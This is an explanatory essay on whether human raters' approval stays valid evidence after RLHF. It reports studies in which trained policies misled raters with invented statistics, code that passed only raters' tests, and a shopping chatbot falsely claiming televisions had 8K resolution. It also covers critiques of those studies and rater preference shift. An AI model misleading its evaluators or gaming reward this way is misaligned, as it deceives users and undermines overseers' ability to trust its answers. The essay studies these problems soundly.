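Fresh labels are a reliable check only if a rater's approval is as good evidence of a correct answer for the trained policy as it was for the starting policy. It won't be if training makes wrong answers more convincing, because raters will then approve more of them. To find out whether this happens, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer but raters have trouble finding it.

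### A test on reading and programming

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (A different team compared the accuracy of ten reward models.) Each item in their reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, had a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers: the right one and the wrong one that people chose most often. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was right. The policy picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, the policy wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (about 34 per problem), which run it on set inputs and check the output.

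The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters with PPO. For reading, they trained one policy against a reward model that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing its two simplest unit tests. This reward correlated with raters' judgments at 0.59, almost as strongly as raters' judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

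Human raters then judged the answers that the policies gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which answers came from which stage. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

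| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted as right, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more often correct than before. In the first column, raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that both policies got wrong, so it doesn't depend on the trained policy failing on different questions. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the errors, because the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine out of ten of them still made more mistakes on those programs.

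The trained policies' wrong answers lacked many of the signs of error that raters look for. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, whereas the trained policy's arguments were consistent. Both policies invented evidence, but the trained policy's was more believable. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. On one programming problem, the starting policy's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the rater tried. The trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed every test the rater wrote. It was also harder to read, so the rater had to rely on those tests.

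Wen and colleagues also trained policies on actual correctness and had people judge 160 of the same questions. These policies gave more correct answers, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose much less. Since the training method was the same, the reward probably caused the damage.

### Why new labels would confirm the error

Suppose that raters approve 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and that half of a policy's answers are right. They approve 55% of its answers, and 73% of the approved answers are right. If training raises approval of wrong answers to 48%, as in the programming task, and half of the answers are still right, overall approval rises to 64%, while the share of approved answers that are right falls to 63%. A developer who checked the policy with fresh labels from the same raters would see an improvement of nine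 percentage points.

Retraining the reward model on those labels would not help. The earlier model of a score as quality plus error can be extended by splitting the error in two:

$$r = q + m + e$$

Raters' choices depend on $q + m$, where $q$ is quality and $m$ is whatever misleads the raters. The reward model predicts this sum with some error $e$. With enough fresh labels, $e$ shrinks towards zero, but the reward model then reproduces the raters' mistakes more accurately too. If a wrong answer is 1 point worse than a right one but 1.5 points more persuasive, raters will choose it 62% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model that scores the wrong answer half a point higher matches their preferences exactly, and PPO will make such answers more common. The usual check, agreement between the reward model and raters, measures only $e$.

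Gold-model experiments set $m$ to zero by definition, so they cannot detect this problem. That requires a record of the truth separate from both the training reward and the raters' judgments, and Wen and colleagues had all three.

### Faults in the experiment

The size of the effect is in doubt, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage in the reading task to fewer than 500 tokens. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged the shortened text insufficient to answer the question, so the policy had little chance of being right. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the trained policy chose the same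 answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated that training with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could read whole passages. They also gave the passage to the reward model and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the model or the prompts.

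These results weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. A policy that can raise its reward by being right may well do so. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and used no human raters, so they didn't test whether people would catch the remaining wrong answers. They found a milder fault in the programming experiment, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. No one has repeated that experiment without the fault.

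The original human judgments are still informative about the policies that people judged. Those policies were trained with a scorer that could not check whether answers were true, and their wrong answers fooled experienced raters who had the passage. Developers face the same situation whenever a task is too long or too specialised for raters to check. The first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was not given the passage because the human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text. The critics point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

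*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with Wen and colleagues' results. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a simulated marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. This doesn't establish that anyone believed the misleading language, but it does show that candour fell as satisfaction rose.

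### More time, expertise and help

Giving raters more time should reduce their mistakes, and the reading task relies on this, since its answer key came from people without a time limit. Judgments from slower or more expert raters can validate ordinary raters' labels on a sample of answers, but they can't reveal errors that the experts share. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' skill or time, which they name as a limitation. Their task-specific reward model was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and raters still accepted far more wrong answers after training against it. But that reward model was not given the passage, so the result is weak evidence about whether unhurried labels would work in a sound experiment.

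Access to information may not be enough either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging an AI system that was usually but not always right. In the first, some participants had to consider the system's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. In the second, participants could research GPT-4's long answers online, and half also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The researchers concluded that it is difficult to help such judges in a meaningful way.

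AI-written critiques have produced clearer gains. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of datasets with expert-confirmed errors, cites earlier work in which people who saw a model's critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), an AI system answered 46% of a set of Chinese university-entrance mathematics questions correctly. People reached 53% accuracy when they critiqued its answers and 56% when they critiqued critiques of those answers.

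Researchers can therefore measure how much a critique improves a rater's accuracy on tasks with known answers. They know much less about flaws that neither the critic nor the rater notices, which training would favour if developers used assisted labels as the reward. The gains above come from answers that had not been optimized to get past an assisted rater. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a small feasibility study of reviews of conference papers, warns that a very detailed AI critique may also anchor the human judgments that follow, because it determines which issues the reviewer considers. A critique could therefore lower one part of $m$ and add another that comes from the critic.

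Wen and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify misleading answers from the policy's activations, without relying on raters. It did little better than guessing on the policy they had trained, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Judging after the outcome

Raters can judge advice more accurately once they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that met the requirement, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 25% more than necessary gave 0.8.

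A larger language model played both customer and rater during training. When it rated the chatbot right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot told the customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In another version, called hindsight simulation, the model simulated the purchase and its result before rating the chatbot. The chatbot trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions qualified.

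Two hundred people then each used one of the two chatbots and rated it on a five-point scale, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

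Judged by new immediate ratings, the two chatbots would have seemed equally good. These ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the second chatbot but not for the first. The experiment is strong evidence that a policy trained on momentary approval can mislead people, and that a trained policy does not have to mislead them. It also used real raters, though the training labels were simulated.

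Hindsight validates ratings against consequences that the rater sees. Participants who bought nothing got no new information, so their second ratings could not reveal that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Many consequences also take years or depend on several later decisions, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture these. They argue that an inaccurate simulator can still help, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. It could still learn to recommend products that the simulator consistently overrates, so someone has to check the simulator against real outcomes.

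### Estimating how often raters are wrong

Developers can also measure rater error and correct for it. They mix problems with known answers into each batch and record how often raters approve right answers ($s$) and wrong ones ($f$). If raters approve a share $A$ of the other answers, the share that is really right is

$$c = \frac{A - f}{s - f}$$

In the earlier example, $A$ is 64%, $s$ is 80% and $f$ is 48%, so $c$ is 50%, the correct value. A developer who still used the 30% measured for $f$ before training would get 68% for $c$. The error rates, like the labels, therefore have to come from the current policy's answers. The estimate also becomes less precise as raters become easier to mislead. With 1,000 judgments, its margin of error grows from about six percentage points before training to nine afterwards, even if $s$ and $f$ are known exactly.

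This method validates the approval rate for problems like the ones with known answers. The raters' error rate on legal questions or personal advice remains unmeasured, and it may be higher because such answers are harder to check. The answer keys are also imperfect, since a program can pass 34 tests and fail on another input, and the reading answers came from people, who can make mistakes even when they aren't rushed.

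### Raters whose standard changes

In the examples so far, the truth stayed fixed and raters misjudged it. The freelancer who believed the invented statistics would presumably change her mind if someone showed her that the passage didn't contain them. But reading many of a policy's answers may also change what raters want, and then showing them a fact they had missed would not change their minds.

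*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) studied nine people who build products with language models as they graded a model's attempts to list the well-known people, companies and other entities named in tweets. Five of them reinterpreted a criterion while grading. Two, for example, began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After they saw how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

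The participants may have learned what was reasonable to ask, or they may have lowered their standard to fit the model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises but doesn't answer the same question about experts who revised their criteria after seeing outputs. Agreement among people who saw the same outputs doesn't answer it either, because they tend to revise in the same direction.

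Health researchers call a related problem response shift. Patients rate their quality of life before and after an illness, and the illness changes how they rate it. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists three forms, taken from Sprangers and Schwartz's 1999 definition. In recalibration, a patient's internal scale moves, so pain the patient once rated 7 now gets a 4. In reprioritization, some parts of life come to matter more than others. In reconceptualization, the patient means something different by "quality of life". *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* points out that the respondent is the standard for a self-report, so there is no external standard of known accuracy to calibrate it against.

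Pairwise comparison protects raters' labels from the simplest recalibration, since judging every summary one point more harshly doesn't change which of two summaries a rater prefers. It doesn't protect them from the other two. Suppose summary A scores 3 for detail and 1 for brevity, while B scores 1 for detail and 3 for brevity. A rater who gives detail 60% of the weight and brevity the rest prefers A. If months of reading short summaries reduce the weight she gives detail to 40%, she prefers B, even though she has read both summaries correctly.

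Exposure to AI can change people's judgment without their noticing. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which interacting with a biased AI system increased the bias in people's own judgments more than interacting with other people did. Some perceptual judgments have a correct answer, so exposure can lead people to judge wrongly as well as change their standards.

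Adding raters does not remove a shift they all share. If each rater's standard moves by half a point in a random direction, the average over 100 raters moves by about 0.05 points, but if they all move the same way, it moves by the full half point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this argument about stressful working conditions, which could shift many raters' preferences together. They present this shift as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, but have no data yet.

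Some raters may have no settled standard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from their data. For 18.6% of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, but average ratings moved by 13 points out of 100, which suggests that the inconsistent answers leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating and rewording questions to find inconsistent raters. These checks would not find someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative", or someone who is fooled by the same answer every time.

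### Why a changed standard leaves no agreed truth

Experienced raters can judge old pairs again, or their choices can be compared with those of new recruits. Either check can show that their standard has changed, but not which standard is right. If the old standard is right, the new labels are contaminated, but if the raters have learned to recognise better summaries, the old labels are out of date. Unit tests can show whether raters misjudged a program, but the only available evidence about summaries is human judgment.

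*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. In its notation, $\theta$ is a person's state of mind, including preferences and beliefs, and $R_\theta$ is how that person would evaluate the AI's actions in that state. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every $R_\theta$ the person could come to have.

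In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he never wants to see them, but seeing them makes him always want to. If each action is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the first scores -100 and every later one scores 100, so the system gains 300 points over five steps by converting him. Scoring every action by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing.

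Most people would side with the original Bob because of the details of the story. The same mathematics could also describe someone who resists a change and is later glad of it, such as a student who dislikes serious novels until a course teaches her to enjoy them. Raters who grow used to a policy's style could resemble either case, and we could not tell which from their labels alone.

Pooling labels from every round, which worked best in the simulated experiments, mixes raters' earlier and later standards in proportions set by the labelling schedule. Using only the newest labels adopts the later standard, which the policy helped to form. A developer could train only on pairs that both standards rank the same way, which favours neither, but those pairs give no guidance on the qualities in dispute. Before asking whether the scores are valid for those qualities, someone has to decide what the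 summaries are for.
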